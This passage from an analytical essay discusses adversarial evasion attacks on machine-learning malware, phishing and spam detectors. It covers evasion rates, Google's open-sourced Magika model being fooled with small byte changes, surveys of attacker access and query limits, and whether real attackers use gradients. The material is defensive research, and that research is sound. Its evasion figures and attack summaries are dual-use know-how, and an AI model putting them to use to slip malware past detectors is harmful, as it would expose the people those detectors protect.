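The evasion rates in the table cover only the common set, the files that all nine versions flagged before the attack. At the strictest false-positive limit, only 54 of September's 1,337 malware samples qualified. The share was highest in November at the loosest limit, where 541 of 1,210 qualified. An attack has to lower the scores of such confidently detected files further than usual, so the 12.9% probably understates the evasion rate for all the malware that the undefended detector flags. The figures in the table's last column are probably too low for the same reason, since they apply the common-set rates to every detected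 file.

Even with a common set, a reader who compares only evasion rates could pick the wrong detector. The version with the lowest black-box evasion rate, 3.2%, misses 69% of unaltered malware. The undefended version would let as much malware through only if the attack succeeded on about 57% of the files that version flags.

An attacker may gain more from the detector's ordinary misses than from the attack. The undefended version missed 29.7% of the unaltered malware, and the black-box attack added only about nine percentage points. An attacker with no access to the detector could have got that 29.7% through by sending the files unaltered. Label errors might account for some of these misses, since a harmless file in the malware feed counts as a miss if the detector passes it. But they would have to account for more than two-thirds of the misses for the attack to have added more than the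 genuine misses that remained.

### When the vendor publishes the model

Outside attackers sometimes get white-box access without breaking into a system. Google released Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, as open-source software, and also used it in Gmail to send attachments to the right specialised malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, found that the public model had the same parameters as the one in Gmail. They made Magika misidentify 90% of malware files by making small changes to them.

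That 90% is the success rate against Magika, not against Gmail's whole system. A misidentified file goes to the wrong scanner, which may still catch it. With Gmail's permission, the researchers showed that some of their altered files got through the entire system, but the overall evasion rate could be well below 90%.

Nasr and colleagues then developed a defence that assumes the vendor keeps a few parts of the system secret, and Google deployed it. Against this defence, a well-resourced attacker succeeded only 20% of the time, even when changing almost four times as many bytes. Keeping secrets is a reasonable defence here, as it is with passwords, provided the secrets are few and the vendor can replace them. The case also shows that an outsider's access depends on the vendor's decisions, so researchers can't assume it is the same for all malware detectors.

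### How much access organisations give

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% reported the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, and 34.6% reported the access needed for a black-box attack. Almost half (48.1%) said that outsiders couldn't query the model.

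These percentages include people who skipped questions, so they understate access somewhat. About a quarter of the respondents left at least one of the four main access questions blank. Among the rest, 44% let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs but gave them neither the model nor the training data. A third gave no access.

Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents how many queries an outsider could make. Of the 11 published black-box evasion attacks they compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. They conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries. This is a little unfair to the researchers, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no query limit. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries, and between 24% and 29% allowed the 240 that the black-box attacker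 above could use.

The survey is only a rough guide to malware detectors, because it covered every industry and 13.7% of respondents worked in cybersecurity. Antivirus companies can hardly stop their customers from scanning files, so black-box access to their products is probably more common than the survey's 34.6%. White-box access may be as rare as in the survey, apart from cases like Magika.

### What real attackers do

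Many of the strongest attacks in this literature use gradients, which measure how a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. Calculating a gradient exactly requires access to the model's internals. The 2023 conference slides on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* report that a search of a public database of AI incidents found none caused by a gradient-based attack.

They then asked a well-known security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent web pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Pages in a small sample of the others used simple tricks that had been around for decades.

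This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The company supplied only pages on which the detector was unsure, so the sample would miss a more successful attack that produced a confident "benign". The incident database has a similar gap, because nobody can report an evasion until the victim notices it. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

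In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still knew of very few cases in which real attackers had used gradients to harm a production system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence of a real gradient-based attack on an intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it shouldn't count as a separate finding.

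Real systems also have more parts than most experiments include. Facebook's spam detection, another of the case studies, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. An attacker has to get past every layer and receives only delayed feedback. A 90% evasion rate against the last model would be a poor measure of the chance of getting spam onto the site.

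Practitioners mostly treat attacks on their models as a low priority. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reports that ordinary security threats, such as botnets and stolen resources, seem to worry them more. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave an economic reason in 2022, arguing that fooling the model costs an attacker much less than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable trace in common. He also asked why his company should prioritise these attacks when so many others already got past detection. The cost argument may be out of date, since better coding tools could make that engineering cheaper, but his question about priorities doesn't depend on it.

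### Do benchmarks overstate or understate the risk?

The evidence on access suggests that benchmarks overstate the risk from attacks tailored to one model. Few outsiders have the model, attacks that work on a surrogate may not work on the real detector, and a file that evades the classifier may still have to pass a cloud check or a human analyst's review.

But the same evidence suggests benchmarks understate the risk from other kinds of attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 89% of the papers tested only neural networks, and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks. Most such experiments leave out attackers who write a new program or know from experience what detectors tend to miss. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a case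 in which expert knowledge was enough to fool malware detectors whose designers had prepared for attacks.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different attackers. The second seems more important for operators at present. In the one experiment here that allows a comparison, ordinary misses accounted for about three times as much undetected malware as the black-box attack added. As in the risk calculation for network detectors, the success rate of attackers with no special access probably matters most, because there are more of them.

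This complicates the earlier advice to leave out files that the detector had already missed. Leaving them out is the right way to measure an attack, but it also removes malware that evades the detector unaltered. A study should therefore report the detection rate on recent, unaltered malware next to the evasion rate. An analyst should also check a sample of the missed files, because a harmless file mislabeled as malware would look like malware that the detector missed.

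Researchers could also measure the money and effort an attack takes. Only three of the 88 papers gave a monetary cost, and none counted human effort. Most attack papers count queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Submission order is only a rough measure of effort, because the teams may have started at different times, but an attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method.
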